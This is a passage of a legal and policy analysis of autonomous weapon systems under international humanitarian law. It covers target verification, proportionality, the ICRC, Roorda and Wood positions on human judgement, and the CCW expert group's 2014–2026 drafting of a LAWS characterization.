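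Attackers must make every feasible effort to verify that a target is lawful, but they don't have to be right. They may consider the danger to their own troops in getting a closer look and the other demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft. States disagree about how sure an attacker must be. Britain presumes that a target is protected only if the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief and rules out mere speculation. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, and that the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of misidentification.

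Norway's standard is the easiest to apply to a trained network, because it means that more than half of the flagged objects must be targets. In the invented valley, 48 percent of the objects the network flagged were targets at one threshold and 74 percent at a stricter one. On those averages, a weapon that attacked everything it flagged would meet Norway's standard only at the stricter threshold. Sari's variable standard resembles the formula for setting a detector's threshold, so an engineer who keeps the default threshold has made part of a legal judgement, perhaps without realising it.

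### How the elements fit the targeting process

Verification in NATO's deliberate cycle takes several steps. Lawyers advise during target development, and validation produces a formal legal conclusion. But this conclusion concerns a file at headquarters, and the attack may come weeks later. Only positive identification confirms that the object the crew is about to hit is the target in the file. In dynamic targeting, one team may do all of this within minutes, and tracking preserves the identification by keeping the same object in view.

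| Element | Main step in the deliberate cycle | Nearest stage of automation | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Discovery, development | Information acquisition | The crew gathers more just before firing |
| Assessing reliability | Quality control | Information analysis | It tests earlier conclusions and adds none about the target |
| Legal characterization | Validation, then the commander's approval | Between information analysis and decision selection | It depends partly on the advantage of destroying the object |
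| Individuation | Positive identification | Information analysis | It comes after the decision to attack |

The last row of the table simplifies what happens in practice. Sari cites Ekelhof's observation that a crew may obtain a formal positive identification from a single intelligence source that doesn't show whether the object is a lawful target. A crew can therefore follow the procedure correctly and still not meet the legal duty.

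All four elements belong in or near the first two stages, while the American label depends on who selects and engages the target. The label therefore doesn't account for the recognition that a SPICE-250 must still do, without an operator watching, after a pilot has assigned its target. Sari holds that an operator who has chosen a specific target must verify it before launch, and does not consider such weapons part of the main difficulty. That seems right for a missile already locked on, but less convincing for a bomb that still has to find its target among similar objects, because individuation is unfinished at release.

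### Harpy and a wider use of the SPICE-250

Sari uses two cases to show how people and weapons can share the duty. In the first, a Harpy searches for enemy radars. People complete the legal characterization before launch, when they decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and set the signal library and how closely a signal must match it. The weapon then gathers some of the information, assesses that information's reliability against the set standard, and individuates the target by establishing that a particular transmitter is one of the radars its users meant.

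According to Sari, the Harpy's share of the duty is modest for two reasons. It recognises a target by the hostile signal that defines the category, so it applies the operator's legal judgement directly. It also attacks as soon as it confirms the match, so it doesn't have to track one object among many.

The first reason may be too generous. A signal identifies a model of radar, and several countries may own the same model. If a neutral state's ship is using that model nearby, the library can't show whose radar it is. People have to rule out that possibility when they choose the area.

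The second case is Sari's hypothetical wider use of a weapon like the SPICE-250, sent to find air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. People have approved both categories of target, set the level of certainty and written the rules for choosing between targets. The weapon carries out every step from the search to the final match.

Both weapons have the profile (3,3,3,3), but the second performs more of the tasks that the law requires. It has to maintain the identification while it tracks a target, and it recognises targets by learned features that stand in for the legally relevant ones. An officer has judged that self-propelled guns are lawful targets, but the network has learned only whichever patterns separated those guns from other objects in its training images, such as a long barrel above a tracked hull. If a drilling machine has similar patterns, the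 weapon treats it as a lawful target even though the officer never considered it. How closely the weapon follows the officer's judgement depends on how well the learned patterns match the legal category, which only testing can show.

The link would be weaker still if the weapon changed those patterns or its confidence threshold by itself. Sari suggests that this would make it harder to distinguish applying a legal characterization from making a new one. Rafael describes learning that takes place before the strike, so this concern is about a possible design, not a known feature of the bomb.

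### What remains open at activation

When the Harpy takes off, its operator has no particular radar to confirm. Sari concludes that nobody can complete verification at activation if the weapon will choose the individual target. The duty to verify is not fulfilled until a person or a machine has identified the object.

Proportionality then remains undecided too, because the expected harm depends on where the target is. Suppose an area contains 20 rocket launchers. Nineteen stand in empty fields, where a strike would kill no civilians, and one stands beside a block of flats, where a strike would kill 40. A commander might accept the average of two civilian deaths per strike, but an operator who activates the weapon without knowing which launcher it will find can't judge whether that particular attack is proportionate.

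The choice of weapon and the choice between targets raise the same difficulty, since both depend on what is near the target. Sari sees three ways to meet these duties after activation:

1. The weapon sends information back, and a person makes the assessment. This needs a working link and slows the attack. It would also lower the grade for decision selection from 3 to 2 or 1.
2. The weapon makes the assessment. Sari reports almost universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and that current AI can't make the judgements of context and value it requires.
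3. The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a possible danger to civilians, so that nobody has to weigh that danger against the military advantage. This demands less of the technology but makes the weapon much less useful. Avoiding every civilian object, such as a shed or a parked car, is also harder than avoiding people.

The third option looks the most practical in open country, but it relies on the weapon detecting civilians, and a camera can't see a family inside a house. Assuming that no civilians are present because none were detected would repeat the Gettysburg crew's mistake with the missing friendly signal.

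### The ICRC's case for judgement before launch

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the user of a weapon that selects its own target cannot know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Under the paper's reading, however, the law of attack presupposes human judgement about the circumstances. People may give technical tasks to a machine, but they must determine for themselves whether an attack is lawful.

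The ICRC therefore treats each engagement by such a weapon as an attack that begins at activation. For support, it points to a landmine treaty under which several rules about attacks apply when someone lays the mine. The user has to assess every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

Nobody could do this for a large city over a week, so use of the weapon must be strictly limited. The ICRC wants targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and the strike. A warship is a military objective by nature, but a house is one only while soldiers are using it or intend to, and a general target profile can't capture every circumstance that matters. The status of people is even harder to predict, because a soldier can surrender or be too badly wounded to fight a moment before the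 weapon fires.

In August, the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and limit all others to targets that are military objectives by nature. The ICRC (2026) also warned that weapons designed to attack people might spread to policing, where human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

The ICRC objects separately to weapons whose effects users can't understand, predict or explain, and compares using them to blind firing. The treaty rule it proposes covers effects that people can't "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Without that qualifier, the rule could exclude almost any trained network. Good tests in the conditions of use might meet the proposed standard for a simple detector, but would be less likely to meet it for a swarm, whose behaviour the ICRC thinks a commander could hardly anticipate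 from probabilities.

Sari argues that the ICRC's demand for human legal judgement before activation leads to a dilemma. If people must finish every legal assessment before activation, when nobody can yet identify the specific target, then all weapons that choose their own targets are unlawful, which the ICRC doesn't believe. The alternative is to accept that machines may carry out some legal assessments, and Sari finds nothing in the protocol against it. The protocol imposes the duty on people but doesn't prescribe the tools they use. For example, a weapon that holds fire when its confidence is too low applies the rule that attackers must treat doubtful objects as civilian.

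The dilemma is less severe when the limits are very tight. Suppose reliable reconnaissance shows that a closed valley contains four vehicles, all enemy tanks, and no civilians. A commander who sends a weapon to attack vehicles there for ten minutes has assessed every possible target, even though the weapon will determine the order of attack. Here the ICRC's approach comes close to individuation before launch, but falls short because the weapon still has to recognise the tanks.

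The two positions differ more clearly in the case of the 20 launchers. On the ICRC's approach, the commander must not activate the weapon unless the limits keep it from making the strike beside the flats. On Sari's, activating it could be lawful if the weapon, or a person watching through it, could reliably detect the flats and withhold the strike. A better weapon could therefore justify a wider mission under Sari's reading, while under the ICRC's the main constraint is how much people can foresee.

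On Sari's reading, if people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, they must take part in verification, other things being equal. Their involvement is unnecessary only if the military disadvantage of involving them would clearly outweigh any protection it gave, and the weapon can verify targets to the required standard. This test is demanding, but its effect depends heavily on who decides whether the military disadvantage of slowing down is too great.

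### The last human act

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that no rule requires a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians or to judge proportionality. The attack must be lawful, and people can ensure this through how they use a weapon as well as through what it can do. A weapon that can't recognise civilians may be lawful to use where there are none.

Roorda considers the decisive human act to be the last one that can affect the outcome, which follows a long planning process. Staff check the intelligence and the law when they validate a target, and reject weapons they expect to cause excessive harm. The commander assigns a unit and passes on any restrictions, which may be stricter if the commander doubts that the unit can comply by itself. Eventually somebody lets the attack pass a point of no return.

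That point is often the moment of firing. For a sniper, it comes when they pull the trigger. But for a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes when reprogramming is no longer possible. For a platform that will search an area and fire at any enemy tank it finds, it comes when the platform launches, before anyone has seen a tank.

According to Roorda, the person who makes this decision must know the present situation, how the weapon will behave, how the situation might change before the weapon takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the orders and the law require. If that person isn't convinced that the effects will be lawful, planning has to continue or the attack must stop. Planners can reduce the uncertainty by choosing targets that don't resemble nearby civilian objects, shortening the mission, closing off the area, giving a warning or testing the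 weapon further.

On this account, the boundary between grades 2 and 3 has legal meaning because it marks the point of no return, which has passed at grade 3 but not at grade 2. Activation may therefore come well before the point of no return. A supervised Harop reaches that point only seconds before impact, while a Harpy reaches it at launch.

A weakness of the approach is that it depends on the person knowing which act is the last one, and the tactical director in the 2003 F/A-18 shooting apparently did not know.

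The test of whether the expected effects will be lawful is also ambiguous. If "expected" means the average, the 20 launchers might pass. If it means the effects of each possible strike, Roorda's position is close to the ICRC's. Roorda anticipates that commanders may restrict sophisticated weapons more tightly than simple ones, because they understand less about how a sophisticated weapon will react.

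### How limits set in advance work

Wood (2026) gives the fullest defence of control through restrictions on where and when a weapon is used. A weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration might be able to tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Wood argues that its users can still control it by keeping it away from building sites or launching it at night, when bulldozers are unlikely to be out.

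Some limits come from the hardware. A weapon with a single grenade can't destroy a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Users can also require several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, specify markings that it must never strike, or turn off a sensor that works badly on soft ground. Wood argues that people need to be in what Sean Welsh calls the "policy loop", where people write the rules that a weapon follows, as distinct from the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out.

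The effect of a limit on place or time is easy to calculate. Let n be the number of civilian vehicles the weapon meets and f the share it mistakes for tanks:

Expected wrong attacks = nf

If the weapon mistakes half of all bulldozers for tanks and meets six during the day, it will make three wrong attacks on average. If only one bulldozer is out on one night in ten, it will average one wrong attack every 20 nights. The weapon is no better at recognising bulldozers at night, but it meets far fewer of them. Requiring the three sensors to agree might not help at all, because a bulldozer is large, loud and heavy like a tank, but adding a camera might help.

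Wood accepts that the weapon may still hit a bulldozer but holds that the weapon would remain under human control, just as a grenade does when its fragments hit somebody the thrower didn't see. This is a plausible account of control, but control alone doesn't make an attack lawful. Wood argues that someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but is using it criminally.

Limits on time and place help people meet their legal duties but can't replace them. They make it feasible to foresee possible strikes, as the ICRC requires, and reduce the number of objects that the weapon could mistake for targets. They work best where people have good information about what is there. If someone drives a bulldozer to an emergency repair at midnight, the limit no longer protects the driver, and the weapon can't make up for that lost protection.

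Wood also excludes weapons that learn during a mission, because limits users set in advance are a poor way to control a weapon whose behaviour may later change.

### When a person gives the order but the software does the judging

Wood worries more about some decision-support systems than about weapons that attack by themselves. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think in advance about what it might encounter and take responsibility for releasing it. An officer who receives a recommendation may instead defer to the software, giving the order largely without using their own judgement. Wood calls such systems "will-offloading". Because the officer sees the recommendation first, it also affects how they see everything afterwards.

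Wood doesn't think all decision-support systems have this effect, because design and training make a difference. Some philosophers defend deferring to software that is more reliable than its users. This is reasonable when the software is better at identifying a target and people have no separate evidence. Douer and Meyer found in experiments that people in roughly that position made results worse by intervening. But an accurate identification doesn't settle whether an attack would be proportionate, so an officer who defers on identification still has to consider proportionality.

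The experiments described earlier make the concern credible but don't show how common the problem is among trained officers. The Minab accounts suggest another way the same result could occur. If staff relied on Maven to notice outdated files, whoever ordered that strike may have thought hard about it without assessing whether the information was reliable.

An order to attack does not satisfy the duty of verification merely because a person gave it. The officer must make every feasible effort to check the target, and pressing "approve" without looking at available evidence that could expose a mistake, such as older images or a colleague's note, does not meet that duty. The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, but the law of attack still applies to the people who use them.

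### Where the legal weight falls

The table shows who does the main legal tasks in four cases from the survey of weapons in service. The entries for Habsora are the least certain because they depend on press reports and on how much an analyst really checks.

| Legal task | Harpy (3,3,3,3) | SPICE-250 with an assigned target (0,3,0,3) | Drone with lock-on (0,0,0,3) | Habsora with a guided bomb (2,2,1,3) |
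|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People, then the weapon | People, then the bomb's camera | Operator | Mostly software |
| Assessing reliability | People set the standard and the weapon applies it | People for the target, the bomb for the match | Operator | Software, perhaps an analyst |
| Legal characterization | People, for the category | People | People | A person, perhaps by confirming a suggestion |
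| Individuation | Weapon | Bomb | Operator, then the tracker | Software proposes an address and a person confirms it |
| Proportionality | Open at launch | People, before release | People, before the link fails | People, before the order |

The law of attack requires work at more than one stage, and the American directive's label is a poor guide to whether people or software do that work. The directive doesn't cover Habsora, but if the analyst only confirms what the software proposes, people may do less of the verification for a Habsora strike than for a Harpy attack.

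Information analysis comes closest to being the decisive stage, because most verification happens there. But a rule that restricted only automated analysis would not address proportionality, and it would burden software that labels images for analysts who then check them properly. Decision selection also matters, because someone has to weigh civilian harm there, as does action implementation, which may offer the last chance to call off an attack. It is better to follow each duty from stage to stage and ask who can still perform it.

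Roorda and the ICRC would object that this spreads responsibility too thinly, and they are right that an identifiable person has to answer for an attack. But that person can answer for all of the duties without performing each one. Before the point of no return, they need a reason to believe that someone or something will perform the rest.

A stage profile can support this if its task list adds a column for the legal duty each task serves. In the proportionality row, a commander about to launch a Harpy would have to explain why no radar in the area could be near civilians, or record that nobody checks proportionality.

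## How states have argued over identifying, selecting and engaging

Diplomats who want to regulate autonomous weapons first have to agree which weapons they mean. Governments have worked on this since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its Group of Governmental Experts has done most of the drafting. The Group decides by consensus, so any state can block wording it opposes. Its records show which functions governments think matter, although delegations were also trying to protect their existing weapons from regulation.

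A hypothetical drone shows how much the wording matters. It searches an area for rocket launchers, recognises them by itself and sends pictures to an officer. The officer picks one launcher, the radio link closes, and the drone attacks. Its profile is (2,2,0,3) because the officer can reject a wrong identification and chooses the target, but nobody can stop the attack.

### From four functions to three

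In 2014 the ICRC proposed four critical functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. This is probably as close as the talks have come to the four stages of automation, though the list had no separate function for recognising a target. In April 2015 the ICRC defined "select" to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets as well as choosing them. Sari, who reconstructs the drafting history, notes that the ICRC was not always consistent. Four days after giving this definition, it listed identifying and selecting separately in its closing statement to the same meeting.

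Britain took a different position in 2018, arguing that a gun such as the Phalanx detects targets using parameters its controller has set, but can't both detect and select a target by its own reasoning. It considered automated detection technically possible and less troubling than automated selection. This distinction resembles the one between information analysis and decision selection, but Britain defined selection very narrowly. If a machine that applies human parameters never selects, the Harpy doesn't select either, and hardly any existing weapon would count as autonomous.

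The Group's first agreed conclusion on the subject, in 2019, described autonomy "in the identification, selection or engagement of a target" as an essential characteristic of the weapons under discussion. Identification was now listed separately from selection. Six years later, delegations that wanted "and" between the functions cited this paragraph as their authority, even though it uses "or".

### What "and" and "or" do to the scope

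Sari records that the chair's draft of August 2024 joined the three functions with "and" but also covered systems that only supported them. This support clause was very broad, since much equipment supports an attack without carrying it out. The November draft dropped the clause and required a system to "identify and/or select, and engage" a target.

The four-grade scale gives a rough measure of these changes. Suppose a machine performs a function autonomously if its grade is 2 or 3, and match identification to information analysis, selection to decision selection and engagement to action implementation. The wordings then cover the following shares of the 256 possible profiles:

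| Functions the machine must perform | Profiles covered |
|---|---|
| Identify, select or engage | 224 |
| Identify and/or select, and engage | 96 |
| Select and engage | 64 |
| Identify, select and engage | 32 |

Changing "or" to "and" removes six-sevenths of the profiles covered. Profiles are combinations of grades, so the share of real systems removed could be much larger or smaller. Still, the table shows why delegations argued over the choice of word. Read literally, "or" covers the fire-and-forget missile, whose profile is (0,0,0,3), because it completes the engagement by itself. With "and", a weapon is excluded if a person does any one of the three tasks.

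The drone identifies and engages targets, so the November 2024 draft would cover it even though an officer selects them. A definition that joined all three functions with "and" would exclude it.

### Why "identify" disappeared and came back

In May 2025 the chair removed "identify", so that the text described a system that can "select and engage a target". The reasoning was that a machine normally has to identify a target before selecting it, so "select" already included "identify". Many delegations liked the shorter version because it offered fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate phases of targeting, and that merging them could blur the boundary with weapons outside the Group's remit.

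The disagreement took up much of the September 2025 session. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists two revisions of the relevant section and a separate paper on the critical functions, issued on three consecutive days. The ICRC proposed restoring "identify", reversing its 2015 position. It also proposed defining identification as a system scanning its surroundings and matching a person or object against a preset target profile.

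The chair restored the word in the Group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) but left out the definition. A new subparagraph said that a weapon would not be excluded from the characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) just because a human operator had set the parameters of its targets. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair added it to address the concern that a third verb would narrow the scope. The subparagraph also ruled out the argument Britain had made in 2018.

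The missing definition left a real problem, because delegations had used "identify" in at least five ways. Sari distinguishes them:

- Detecting that something is there, which is mostly information acquisition.
- Confirming that an object is the particular target a person chose.
- Matching an object against a target profile, which is information analysis and has become the dominant meaning.
- Building the target profile, which people do before activation.
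- Concluding that the object is a lawful target.

Two delegations could therefore agree that a weapon must "identify" its target but disagree about whether a particular weapon does. Sari concludes that identification is never fully automated, even in an autonomous weapon, because people always do some of it in advance. Selection raises the same difficulty because people choose the category of target and the machine chooses the individual target. Sari would therefore focus less on the words joining the functions and more on how each function is divided between people and the machine.

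That is close to the case for a stage profile, but separating the verbs still creates a problem. If "select" means only choosing among identified targets, a government that wanted to keep its weapon outside the rules could argue that a weapon which always attacks the first match never selects. Sari's narrow meaning avoids this, because committing to attack an object instead of continuing to search is also a choice.

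### The exclusion for targets that a person has fixed

Even with "identify" restored, some states warned at the March 2026 session that the new subparagraph might cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles, which armed forces have used lawfully for decades. A homing missile recognises its target after launch, using features that a person has set. The chair responded by adding an exclusion for cases where the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack had chosen the specific target. By June the exclusion covered anyone who "determines the specific target or group of targets".

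There is a good legal reason to treat these weapons separately. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains that a person who has picked the target in advance can finish verifying it before launch.

Most of the disagreement was over the words "group of targets". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 31 August, records the objections. Pakistan argued that armed forces usually define groups by their characteristics, so if "all launchers of this model" counted as a group, the exclusion would cancel the rule that setting parameters doesn't take a weapon out of scope. The ICRC raised the same concern about "tanks in general", and Switzerland raised it about all the tanks in a populated area over a long period.

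The chair proposed "specific group of targets", while the ICRC and several states preferred "group of specific targets". The word order matters for some real designs. CNAS (2021), an American research institute, describes a missile designed to carry six submunitions, each able to search for and attack an armoured vehicle. If an officer fires it at a column of tanks, the officer has chosen a specific group, so the chair's wording excludes the missile. Under the ICRC's wording, one could question whether the officer had determined each tank, since the submunitions select which ones to hit. The chair's wording is closer to the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which also allows a "specific target group".

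Brazil raised a problem that neither word order solves. A loitering munition might search for its assigned target for hours or days, and the target could move next to a school in that time. Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the engagement. Ireland agreed that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. This seems right, because choosing a target in advance doesn't determine what will be near it when the weapon strikes.

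Other states feared that the text would cover too much. China wanted to delete the sentence about human-set parameters because it might bring in ordinary missiles. Czechia was concerned about air defences and the systems that protect vehicles from rockets, because these have to react very quickly. Norway saw no problem with covering close-in guns and some fire-and-forget munitions, because they raise no particular concerns about human control and the characterization itself creates no obligations. It accepted the exclusion to reach agreement, but regarded the June text as a marked step back.

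Both fears arise because a homing missile and a loitering munition can use similar seekers and software to recognise a target. They differ in how much a person has decided before launch and how long the weapon then searches, but a list of functions does not show either of these differences.

### The wording of 4 September 2026

On the afternoon of 31 August, the chair offered a revision with three main changes, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. The weapon's parts would have to "operate together" instead of being "functionally integrated", the weapon would use lethal force, and the exclusion would require people to determine the moment of engagement as well as the target. When delegates began reading through the whole report on 3 September, the chair asked them to leave aside paragraph 25, which contained the characterization, because it might still change, according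 to the United Nations transcript.

The Group adopted its report the next evening, and the UN's disarmament office lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes paragraph 25, which describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological ...". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", must do so "in a way that results in loss of life", and must need no "intervention by a human being operating the system".

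| | June 2026 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Identify, select and engage | The same three |
| Test | The system "can" perform them | The system "is capable of" performing them |
| Parts of the system | Functionally integrated | Operating together |
| Deaths | Not mentioned in the main sentence | Engagement results in loss of life |
| Exclusion | Specific target or group of targets | Specific target or specific group of targets |

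The mention of deaths was a concession to Russia, the United States, India and Israel, which had wanted lethality in the main sentence. Norway had objected that a definition based on effects might leave people unable to classify a weapon until after they had fired it. In a statement shortly before adoption, recorded in a United Nations transcript, the chair responded that the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of engagement, so a weapon that could kill is covered even if a particular attack only destroys a radar. Neither what the weapon was designed for nor its main function matters. The Group had considered proposals based on design but had not adopted them.

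The chair also answered Pakistan's objection, saying that a "specific group" is one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people name only a class of target and the system decides which members to attack, the weapon stays within the characterization. This reading is right, but it depends partly on a statement made at the meeting, and a government that wants a wider exclusion may give that statement less weight than the text.

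Sari's main criticism is of the phrase "operating together". The chair thought it meant the same as "functionally integrated", but Sari doubts this. A military weather station, for example, can send data to a missile battery that could fire without that data. Under the "operating together" wording, such equipment might become part of an autonomous weapon system merely because it can contribute to finding or choosing a target, and it might then need its own legal review. In a network, the sensor that finds the target and the computer that chooses it may also change from one attack to the next, so nobody could say in advance what the system consists of.

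However, an advantage of this breadth is that it covers a pair of drones in which one identifies vehicles for the other to attack, even though neither performs all three functions alone.

The invented drone has been in and out of scope several times:

| Wording | Is the drone covered? |
|---|---|
| ICRC, 2014 | No, because an officer selects |
| ICRC, 2015 | Unclear, because it does everything under "select" except choose |
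| Britain, 2018 | No |
| Group, 2019 | Yes, because it identifies and engages |
| August 2024 | Yes, at least through the support clause |
| November 2024 | Yes |
| May 2025 | Probably not, because an officer makes the choice |
| December 2025 | No |
| June 2026 | No, and the exclusion also applies |
| September 2026 | No, if it can't choose a target by itself |

The condition in the last row comes from the test of capability. Suppose the same drone has a second mode, in which it attacks the best match without asking anyone. It is then capable of all three functions, even when an officer picks the target. The exclusion would probably still take the drone out of scope for an attack in which the officer does so, because the exclusion depends on what people actually do. So the main sentence classifies a weapon by its most autonomous mode, while the exclusion applies to each attack separately.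 Governments will have to decide which matters for rules on buying and exporting weapons, where there is no attack to examine.

### What the November conference had to decide

The Group sent its report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, recommending that the conference endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. At a preparatory meeting in September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained of deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes and called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion and saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

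Britain wanted a new mandate that could win broad support, and China wanted one that all sides could accept. Neither said whether it should be a mandate to negotiate. Because the Group had recommended a decision by consensus, one objection was enough to block Austria's proposal.

Paragraph 25 is a working characterization, and endorsing the elements does not make it a binding rule. The September report expressly allows later changes to it, including adding or removing particular types of weapon. Later negotiations will probably start from it, and the disputes over groups of targets and long searches are likely to return once prohibitions depend on how they are resolved.

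### Whether a legal text should grade the functions

Like a stage profile, the UN texts separate the functions a weapon performs, but they give each function a yes or a no instead of a grade. Their three functions correspond roughly to the last three stages, with searching included in "identify". The phrase "without intervention" presumably puts the line between grades 1 and 2, since a weapon that proceeds unless somebody stops it can attack without intervention. The texts would therefore put a Phalanx whose operator has half a minute to stop it in the same category as a Harpy that nobody can recall.

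Grades would let governments write more precise rules. They could allow a grade of 3 for decision selection against incoming missiles but require 2 or lower against vehicles, which would meet Czechia's concern without exempting whole types of weapon. Grades would also make it harder for governments to evade rules through wording. A government that denied that its weapon "selects" targets would still have to state who picks the individual target and whether anyone can stop the attack.

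The case against writing grades into a treaty is mostly practical. Because a weapon's grades can change from one use to the next, a treaty that prohibited a grade would often prohibit a setting, which inspectors can't see. Manufacturers would also have a reason to add a stop button that earns a grade of 2 but gives the operator too little time to use it. Agreement would also be very hard to reach. The chair warned delegations that "every word added is a possible bone of contention", and they had spent years negotiating three verbs. Türkiye joined the consensus while putting on record that the text doesn't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A table of required grades would have to settle whether such control is required at each phase.

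In August, Pakistan drew a useful distinction between a characterization, which sets the scope of the work, and the prohibitions and regulations, which come elsewhere. The sentence that sets the scope should be broad and simple and leave out grades, so that a government that disputes its grades cannot also dispute whether the rules apply. Grades fit better in the legal review that a state carries out before it adopts a weapon. A future instrument could require states to record who performs each function and the last point at which a person can intervene, without fixing a number that every weapon must meet.
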